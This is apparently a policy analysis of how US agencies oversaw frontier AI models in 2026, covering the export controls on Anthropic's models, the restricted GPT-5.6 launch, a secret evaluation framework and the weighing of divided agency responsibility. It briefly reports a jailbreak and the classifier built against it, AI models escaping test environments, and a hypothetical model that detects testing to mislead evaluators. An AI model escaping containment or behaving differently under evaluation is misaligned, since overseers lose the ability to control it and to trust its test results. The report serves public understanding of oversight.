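Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also flags more harmless requests from programmers, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model. CAISI tested the classifier, and its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute. On June 30, Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion and withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access the next day.

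At the same time, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, supply computing power for government tests, and assign its own staff to help. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) quickly and join the Treasury-run clearinghouse for software flaws. Some of these promises continued existing work, and Anthropic presented them all as voluntary, although a company trying to get its best products back on the market is in a poor position to refuse.

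The dispute also showed that the government and the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. The government would need to check the scores because the companies would be grading flaws in their own products. Even a rough scale, though, would make it easier to argue about whether a recall was justified.

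### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the science office (OSTP), wanted the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

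Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the strongest version was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the limits as a "short-term step" but said they kept the best tools away from defenders, among others.

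CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company. But OpenAI also said it had received a green light (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

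Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, but he didn't say what they were. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Amazon, with the Treasury Secretary | The White House cyber and science offices |
| Who tested | CAISI | CAISI |
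| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI formally, under pressure from the White House and Commerce |
| Legal basis | Export law | None cited; a request |
| Restricted | June 12 to July 1; some Mythos 5 partners regained access from June 26 | June 26 to July 9 |
| What ended it | A new classifier, more tests, and withdrawal of the controls by BIS | More tests and unspecified changes |

CAISI is the only federal tester named in public accounts of both cases. NSA may also have tested the models, but its classified benchmark wasn't due until August. Although the June order had largely sidelined CAISI in cyber testing, the agency did much of the publicly reported work, probably because it already had agreements with both companies and staff who knew how to run the tests.

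### What is known about the August framework

OpenAI described its limited release as a stopgap until the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't say what was in it or when companies would start using it.

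Under the process outlined in the order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The framework is supposed to add working rules, such as how officials must protect the model from thieves and disloyal insiders, what they may use it for, and what they must keep confidential. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says people expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way, which would make the GPT-5.6 review a reasonable guide to it.

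Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4, the White House went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Attending the meeting doesn't mean a company signed up, and the administration hasn't published a list of participants.

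Other important points are also unknown:

- how officials choose the trusted partners, and whether foreign governments can qualify
- how the framework treats open-weight models, which came up at the August meeting
- what happens if the 30 days run out while testers and the developer still disagree

The choice of partners matters because early access to a very capable model is valuable. A security company that gets it first can find flaws before its competitors do. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which a president gives one party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules the public might never find out if it did.

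### The fight over the text

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged this, but said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a request on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It asked for the text, the names of participants and the legal authority for the program. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says it sued Commerce, Treasury and the White House cyber and science offices on September 1. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains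 hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished.

The science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September. The National Cyber Director's office still withheld key documents afterward, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

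Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of the computers where the government keeps unreleased models would help a thief, and companies may have shared trade secrets in their comments. But neither reason applies to the choice of partners or to what happens after a bad test result, so officials could publish those parts and black out the rest.

The secrecy also hurts some companies more than others. A large developer that commented on the draft can plan a launch around the rules, while a smaller one that nobody briefed has to decide whether to join a process it hasn't seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

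### Whether this is licensing in practice

The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, under which releasing one without permission would be illegal. A developer can lawfully release a new model domestically without telling the government, and the June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Critics reply that how the order works in practice matters more than its wording. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval system and that the two cases proved it. The Center for American Progress, well to the foundation's left, reached much the same conclusion in August. Lawfare, a legal publication, put "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in the headline of an October article on the framework's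 open questions.

For 18 days, Commerce required an actual license, not just a de facto one, for any foreigner to use Anthropic's Fable 5. This didn't contradict the order's text, because Commerce was using an export statute, but it makes the order's disclaimer much less reassuring than it sounds.

GPT-5.6 is a closer case. OpenAI needed no legal permission, as the White House says, but officials approved every early customer, and the Commerce Secretary wanted to know that the government had approved the model. OpenAI agreed to this while its main competitor's best models were offline. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. His reply is the critics' best evidence, because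 he runs export controls and was using them as a reason to join a voluntary program.

Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before the launch, and there is no public evidence that it had refused a request about the release. The Center for American Progress therefore goes too far in saying that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic's case shows that the government may still intervene after a developer cooperates. A proper license would give the holder at least some protection.

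Both cases also came before the framework existed. Google said on July 21 that it had shown the government a new cyber model before releasing it, and no public dispute followed, so some reviews may go smoothly. A much better test would come if a developer released a covered model over officials' objections and Commerce had to decide whether to send another letter.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of the pressure on the few developers with the most capable models, but not of the legal rules.

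### Too much control, unknown rules and doubtful authority

People who object to the events of that summer often combine three complaints that need different remedies.

Some think the government exercised too much control. Anthropic said that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that suddenly cutting off foreign users undermined the administration's own program to export American AI. The Anthropic case supports this complaint fairly well, since a worldwide shutdown of nearly three weeks was a large response to the evidence that has become public. The GPT-5.6 case supports it much less, because a 13-day wait is a modest burden if a model is about as good at hacking as Mythos, though defenders who wanted the model also had to wait.

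Many critics accept the control but object to the secrecy. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained about "secret, voluntary rules". Kessler told the House that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. That may be true, but a company can't follow even a short standard if it hasn't seen it. Publishing most of the framework would largely fix this. BIS could also publish a control that names the technical abilities it worries about, as Mayer Brown suggests.

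Publication would not settle whether the government had the authority to act. The administration needed a statute to compel Anthropic because, as Just Security points out, courts would quickly block a permit system without one. The statute it used was written for exports and fits this purpose poorly. With GPT-5.6, the government made an informal request, so there was no order for a court to review. Such a request is gentler than an export control but harder to challenge, and a company that wants smooth reviews of its next model has little reason to try. Only Congress can give the government clear power to stop a domestic release, and a law that did so might well lead to more control.

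The lack of rules also makes it hard to judge the government's motives. The defense department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the June letter was part of the same feud. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration's allies denied this. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence that officials were worried about hacking in general, but OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order after it had launched. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the difference was due to the jailbreak, the timing or the company.

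## How does the White House coordinate the agencies?

Chief of Staff Susie Wiles led the White House's work on frontier-model security in the spring of 2026. On October 4, President Trump assigned coordination to a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The task force has no legal power over the agencies and had published no policy by early December. CISA, which normally works with utilities and hospitals on cybersecurity, has had no visible part in it.

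### The usual offices

Agencies settle disputes about national security mainly through the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947. Suppose NSA wants a new model for its analysts and Commerce wants to keep that model off the market. NSC staff would first call a meeting of officials from both sides. If those officials couldn't agree, their deputy secretaries would try, then the cabinet secretaries, and finally the president would decide. Most disputes end well before they reach the president. The process is slow, but every agency with a stake gets a hearing.

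Several other White House offices also bring agencies together, and their powers differ a lot.

| Office | What it can do | Part in frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSC staff | Convene agencies and take disputes up to the president | The national security adviser receives reports of waivers under NSPM-11 |
| National Cyber Director | Advise on cybersecurity and comment on agencies' cyber budgets | Advised on the classified benchmark; helped ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
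| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advise on science and write policies for research agencies | Helped ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6; DNA screening policy |
| Office of Management and Budget | Review agencies' funding requests and release money Congress has provided | Had to look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection |
| Chief of Staff | Decide what reaches the president, and speak for the president | Led the work on AI security policy |

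The budget office has the strongest everyday power because it may cut the next funding request of an agency that ignores it. The National Cyber Director mostly has to persuade people. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the director's office has shrunk during Trump's second term, which leaves fewer staff for this work.

Wiles was already leading the work on AI policy when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the announcement sped it up, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Wiles and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month. A chief of staff has no special knowledge of AI but can get cabinet secretaries to respond.

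The drafting of Executive Order 14409 showed how fragile this arrangement was. Trump canceled the late-May signing ceremony at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had taken his objections to Trump directly, partly because an earlier draft set a 90-day timeline for companies to submit their models. The version Trump signed on June 2 gave the government 30 days at most, which Sacks called a "game changer". Trump didn't specify his objections at the time, so Sacks may not have been the reason for the cancellation.

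The president settled the argument in about two weeks, which a committee might not have managed. The drawback is that one well-connected adviser can reopen a text that agencies have spent weeks negotiating.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

The task force's name comes from Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered the government to adopt on September 29, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump also met the heads of AI companies that week and said they had signed a voluntary accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as a way for the industry to police itself. Trump then announced the task force on social media and named four officials:

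- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as chair
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is vice chair
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring

Accounts differ on how much authority Clayton shares with the other members of the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and Ferguson as its joint heads. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks are also members.

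Ferguson's agency can sue companies for misleading their customers, which might include a developer that lied about its safety tests. None of the four comes from Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or Health and Human Services, which have much of the relevant expertise. The wider membership, which press accounts don't list in full, may include some of those departments.

Clayton is an unusual choice to lead. A Director of National Intelligence normally coordinates the spy agencies. Clayton will now also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton's access to classified test results and intelligence about Chinese models is an advantage. But the Senate held Clayton's confirmation hearing for the intelligence job only in July, so Clayton was still learning that job when Trump added a second large one. Companies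 and civil-liberties groups may also be uneasy about an intelligence chief overseeing domestic AI policy.

### What it may do, and what it has done

Trump said the task force would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). That wording covers the government's dealings with outsiders and doesn't authorize Clayton to order Commerce to share a test result or the Energy Department to test a model.

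Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) calls it "a group of advisers". Each cabinet secretary therefore keeps the powers that Congress gave the department, and the task force has to persuade the secretary or ask the president for an order. The task force still has influence because it reports directly to Trump and Wiles.

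At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this gave the group 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI that also determines what the federal government is responsible for. Determining those responsibilities matters most for the agencies because it gives the task force a chance to name a lead agency for chemical, biological and nuclear testing, which the published June directives don't do.

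The task force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel made up mostly of experts from outside government. The panel will look at three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for what they do

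The second item puts biological risk back on the White House's public AI agenda. The list doesn't name nuclear weapons, though "dual-use" could cover them. The panel can say which risks are serious, but someone with more authority will have to assign responsibility for them to agencies.

The group met again on November 12. Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to an administration statement. This is a sensible priority because OpenAI and other companies often disclosed the summer's escapes from test environments weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

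Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law protects companies when they share such information. It remained in force past its September deadline but was due to expire in December, and only Congress can renew it. No reporting standard or legal proposal from the group had become public by early December.

### Where CISA is

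Geller reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the plans the day after Trump's announcement. Four weeks later, the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

The security manager of a regional power company probably knows someone at CISA and is unlikely to report a suspicious login to the Director of National Intelligence. CISA is designing a replacement for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let officials and companies discuss weaknesses in private since 2006. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told Cybersecurity Dive that the old council had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. The new council will let CISA set up groups on subjects such as industrial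 control systems and undersea cables, and include operators who had no clear place in the old one.

In a 2022 law, Congress also made CISA responsible for collecting reports of serious cyber incidents from infrastructure companies. On November 12, the task force discussed how to get operators to report attacks, apparently without CISA. Two federal groups could end up asking operators for the same information under different promises of confidentiality.

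The administration has not given a clear public reason for leaving CISA out. One possibility is that the agency is too weak to contribute much. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, said in May that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats are changing and how industry is responding, but that it lacked "the bench strength" (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA has lost staff and cut back its help to operators. If weakness is the reason, leaving CISA out will weaken it further, because companies have less reason to confide in an agency with no influence at the White House.

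CISA may still be helping in private. In October, CISA, NSA and NIST's testing center jointly published guidance on AI agents, so the agencies can evidently cooperate on some things without the task force.

### One official with three jobs

Sean Cairncross left as National Cyber Director in November. Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and has made Clayton acting director. Clayton now leads the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the cyber office. A senior official told Sabin that these jobs overlap and that Clayton intends to lead the cyber office only until the Senate confirms Davies.

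Giving one person all three jobs should reduce the number of meetings, but it also gives the cyber director, who is supposed to speak for the defense of American networks, the same conflict of interest over software flaws that NSA has. If NSA and CISA disagreed about a flaw a new model found, the White House's chief adviser on cyber defense would also head the intelligence community. CISA is poorly placed to argue its side while Trump's nominee to lead it, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, faces opposition from senators in both parties.

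Both offices have acting heads, so a former senior cyber official was exaggerating when they told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". But a former CISA official said that a recent wave of technology outages had shown that the administration struggles to communicate about cybersecurity. Companies need to know which official to believe during an outage.

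By contrast, the White House calls its work on federal systems a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in late November.

### Two letters from the Senate

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have twice asked the White House for a clearer plan. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds is a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They first wrote on October 13 to Clayton and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, after reports that AI models had repeatedly escaped from test environments.

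*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the senators wanted NIST's testing center to lead the writing of safety standards. The center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would test models for biological, chemical and hacking threats, as would universities and private evaluators. NSA and two research agencies could help develop standards and testing facilities for defensive tools. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* adds that the center should get the budget and expertise to keep up with new models. Apart from the role for outside testers, this division of work is fairly close to the one President Biden ordered in 2024.

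There is no known public reply. The senators wrote again five weeks later, on November 17, and didn't mention any answer to their first letter. The second letter went to Clayton alone and dealt almost entirely with cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The senators cited an October episode in which AI uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs millions of websites, and governments and companies shut down sites to patch the flaws.

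This time the senators named CISA, asking it to help get AI-based defensive tools to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses while NIST developed the standards for those tools. They also proposed a national "grand challenge" to cut the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting systems against it, building on an idea from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The plan they requested would assign responsibilities to agencies, set measurable milestones, and specify the money and legal powers needed.

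That is a good description of what the task force's announcement lacked. Two senators can't force Clayton to provide it, but Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January. Cantwell would then be in line to chair the committee and could hold hearings.

### How the Pentagon and NSA split over Anthropic

Trump's February order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology arose from a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over safeguards Anthropic wanted in its government contracts. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the company from military work. NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, and other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal.

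NSA had a strong reason to continue. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, administration officials pressed to let more agencies use the model to find security flaws in their systems. From June, the NSA Director also had to designate covered models, which would be hard to do well without talking to one of the leading developers.

These positions can be reconciled, because a military department can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier in wartime and still want its experts to test the supplier's products. NSPM-11 allows for this through waivers for testing arrangements. But the administration has not said publicly whether NSA received a waiver, and there is no known White House ruling on what else NSA could do with Anthropic. There is no public record of anyone settling the dispute, and each side carried on. Anthropic was still briefing NSA on its encryption research in the second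 half of the year.

That was probably better than strictly enforcing the February order, which would have left NSA knowing less about one of the best hacking models in the world. But Anthropic was still in a strange position, because one part of the department treated it as a security risk while another wanted its help.

### Whether the task force can make agencies cooperate

The task force could plausibly settle the dispute over Anthropic. Hegseth is a member, Michael works for Hegseth, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including NSA. If they agreed, that would end the dispute, and if they didn't, Wiles could take it to Trump. A dispute between Commerce and CISA would be harder to settle, because CISA has no known seat on the task force. The task force hasn't publicly settled any dispute between agencies, though a compromise might well stay private.

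It has much less control over money. Trump announced no budget for it, Congress decides how much each agency gets, and the White House budget director isn't among the four named leaders. Moving staff is more realistic. Kupor's office runs Tech Force, which could send technologists to CISA or NIST, and agencies can lend each other employees. A few dozen people would make a difference at NIST's small testing center, but they wouldn't be enough to replace the staff CISA has lost.

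Clayton's appointment gives Congress and the public a named person to hold responsible, an improvement on the June order's shared leadership. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) called for clear accountability less than two weeks before Trump announced the task force, and IFP has recommended that the White House set clear roles for each agency. Senators can question Clayton, who holds a Senate-confirmed post, but will have more trouble questioning Wiles, since White House advisers rarely testify.

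It is less clear who will be responsible after February. The task force has 120 days to write a report, and nobody has said whether it will stay on to see that agencies act on it. If the report names an agency for each threat, with a deadline and a source of money, Congress can later ask that agency what it did. A report that only describes risks and opportunities would still leave a developer with a worrying biology result unsure which agency has to act on it.

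## Does divided responsibility make oversight weaker?

Divided responsibility weakens oversight of chemical and biological risks, because several agencies each do part of the work and none is required to put it together. It probably helps oversight of hacking risks a little, since NSA and CAISI can catch each other's mistakes. But many of the problems blamed on division have other causes. Even if Congress merged all the agencies, the government would still have too few people who can test a model and no clear power to stop a domestic release.

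### What auditors mean by fragmentation, overlap and duplication

In *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines three terms for work that agencies share. There are examples of all three in frontier AI.

- **Fragmentation** means that more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need and that there is room to improve the service. In biology, CAISI has the AI evaluators, the Energy Department's laboratories have classified facilities, and the health department has the experts on disease.
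- **Overlap** means that agencies have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. NSA and CAISI both test models for hacking ability.
- **Duplication** means that agencies do the same thing for the same people. Critics say this of Treasury's Gold Eagle and CISA's older work on software flaws.

GAO doesn't treat any of these as automatically bad. When it reviewed 18 federal food-assistance programs in 2010, it found that the variety helped families meet needs that no single program covered. It also found that agencies were spending staff time on separate paperwork for similar benefits, and that there was little evidence on whether 11 of the programs worked.

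Much depends on how well the agencies manage the sharing. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists eight leading practices for agencies that work together:

1. Agree on the outcomes they want.
2. Track progress and hold people accountable for it.
3. Build trust and a common vocabulary.
4. Name a leader, and plan for how leadership will last.
5. Settle who does what and how the group makes decisions.
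6. Include everyone with relevant knowledge.
7. Share staff, money and information.
8. Put agreements in writing and keep them up to date.

The government's work on hacking follows perhaps half of these. Executive Order 14409 set deadlines, made the NSA Director responsible for designating models, and involved most of the agencies with expertise in cyberattacks. But it named no leader for the benchmark, Treasury made no specific budget request for its part, and the written framework is secret. Chemical and biological testing follows far fewer. The TRAINS Taskforce brings together many of the right agencies, but no published directive gives them a shared goal, a deadline, a leader with the power to settle disagreements, or a duty to share results.

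### Seventeen assessments with the same hole

GAO has audited one case of many agencies sharing work on AI risk. President Biden's 2023 order told the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess AI's risks to their sectors and report to DHS by January 2024. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked each assessment for six basic steps.

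| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those remedies to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The assessments' main omission was likelihood, which only one of the 17 covered. Without it, an agency can't set priorities. Suppose one kind of attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and another has a 1-in-2 chance of causing $4 million. The average yearly losses are $1 million and $2 million, so the second deserves at least as much attention. An assessment of damage alone would make the first look 250 times worse.

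The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that uses of AI were changing quickly. Most of them had also followed a DHS template that didn't include likelihood or the level of risk. Nine agencies with very different expertise therefore left out almost the same information, largely because they had used the same template. A single agency using that template would probably have made the same mistake 17 times, so this is better evidence of poor coordination than of the dangers of dividing responsibility.

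DHS agreed to fix its guidance but hasn't finished. A new template in August 2024 closed most of the gaps but didn't fully cover the likelihood of risks, and DHS promised the rest by March 31, 2025. GAO reported that, as of February 2026, DHS expected to finish on March 31, 2027, two years late. DHS attributed the delay to a pause in carrying out an infrastructure-security memorandum while the administration reviewed its policy. President Trump had also rescinded the order requiring the yearly AI assessments, days before the second round was due.

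### The case against dividing the work

When each agency is responsible for only part of a problem, a decision can be left to none of them. If a test of a model's biology capabilities produced an alarming result, every agency could do its own job properly and the model could still be released on schedule.

Developers may also get conflicting signals. Anthropic got them from the Pentagon and NSA and, by its own account, from the Commerce Secretary and CAISI. In both cases the two sides already belonged to the same department, so consolidating oversight in one department would not necessarily prevent such conflicts.

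Secrecy makes divided responsibility work less well. Suppose NSA discovers in a classified test that a model can break into a controller used in water plants. NSA may be unable to tell CAISI's uncleared staff how the model did it, so they could keep using tests that miss this skill. But a single agency would have much the same barrier between its cleared and uncleared staff, and would need to clear more people to get around it.

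Dividing responsibility can also weaken oversight because experts are scarce. Suppose the government has 30 people who are expert at testing frontier models, and a thorough evaluation takes a team of ten. Together, they can evaluate three models at once. If they are divided equally among six agencies, each agency has only five people and can't form a full team. Borrowing evaluators through TRAINS only partly solves this problem.

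The last complaint is that nobody takes the blame. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, note that members of Congress can take credit when shared work goes well and blame agencies they don't oversee when it doesn't. Officials can likewise point to another office, as when the head of export controls told a House hearing that analyzing the risk from Anthropic's models was CAISI's job. CAISI's analysis isn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell which office to hold responsible.

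### The case for several agencies

The classic defense of overlap in government is a 1969 article by Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and credited this for its reliability. By the same reasoning, a government that gives each task to only one office has no backup when that office fails.

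Law professors Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space" because "redundancy" suggests that agencies are literally repeating each other's work. They describe several benefits of sharing, the simplest of which is backup. If the regulator of offshore drilling is lax, a Coast Guard inspection may still find that a rig is unsafe. Agencies may also compete to produce better information, and each gives Congress a way to learn of another's failures.

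Sharing responsibility can also protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, because, as Freeman and Rossi explain, lobbying several agencies costs more than lobbying one. In frontier AI, CAISI, the Energy Department and NSA each have some reason to go easy on developers or to misuse what they learn, but their reasons differ, so they can check one another.

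Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, used a mathematical model to study a related problem, in which agencies' preferences may conflict with those of the politicians who assign their work. When they conflict, giving the same task to more than one agency can help the politicians get what they want. For example, if a president wants software flaws fixed but NSA would rather keep a few secret for its own use, it helps if CISA sees the flaws too.

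But all of these benefits require overlap, meaning at least two agencies that can do roughly the same job. The government has this for hacking. It has very little of it for nuclear weapons, where only the weapons laboratories know the right answers, or for biology, where each agency has a different piece and so can do little to back up the others.

Dividing responsibility also protects against capture less than it appears to, because all these agencies answer to the same president. A company or adviser who has influence with the president, as David Sacks had during the drafting of the June order, may not need to persuade anyone else.

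### How much three testers help

Suppose three agencies test a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, which is one twenty-fifth of the chance that a single agency would miss it.

Now suppose that half of each tester's misses come from one shared cause, such as a common benchmark that lacks the crucial question. This cause makes all three miss the danger 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each tester misses it about 11% of the time, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2). All three miss it independently in only about 0.1% of cases (0.9 × 0.111³). The total chance that all three miss it is therefore about 10%, so adding two testers only halves the 20% risk of relying on one.

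Adding more testers who use the same benchmark would hardly help, because the chance that they all miss a danger can't fall below 10%. It would help far more if one of the three testers used completely different methods. Even if that tester still missed 20% of dangers, the chance of all three missing one would drop to about 2.2%. Two fully independent testers who each missed 20% would both miss a danger 4% of the time, which is still better than a hundred testers sharing the flawed benchmark.

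The percentages are only an illustration, but shared causes of error are easy to find. NSA, CISA and Treasury are jointly responsible for building one classified benchmark. This pools their knowledge, but it gives the government one assessment of a model's hacking ability instead of three. CAISI's separate tests are valuable for this reason, even though they look like duplication. A model that can detect testing, or a developer that gives every agency the same unrepresentative version, may mislead them all at once. Pressure from the White House could also push every agency's judgment in the same direction.

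The calculation assumes that one warning is enough, but the agency that spots the danger has to tell someone who can act, and that person has to believe that agency over the two that found nothing.

More testers also mean more false alarms. If three independent testers each wrongly flag a safe model 5% of the time, at least one of them will flag it about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A developer would have reason to complain if each false alarm delayed it by two weeks.

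### How backups can fail

Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, thinks enthusiasts for redundancy overlook its dangers. After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long passages from the article, which describe three ways this can happen.

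One risk of adding a backup is that it can bring down the whole system. In Sagan's example of jet engines, he assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and the plane can fly on any one engine, a plane with one engine crashes about 10 times in 10,000 flights. With two engines the figure drops to about 8, but with three it rises to about 12, because there are more engines that could destroy the others. Theft poses a similar risk for AI. A single theft would compromise an unreleased model however well other agencies protected it, and each additional agency that holds the model is another place from which a spy could steal it.

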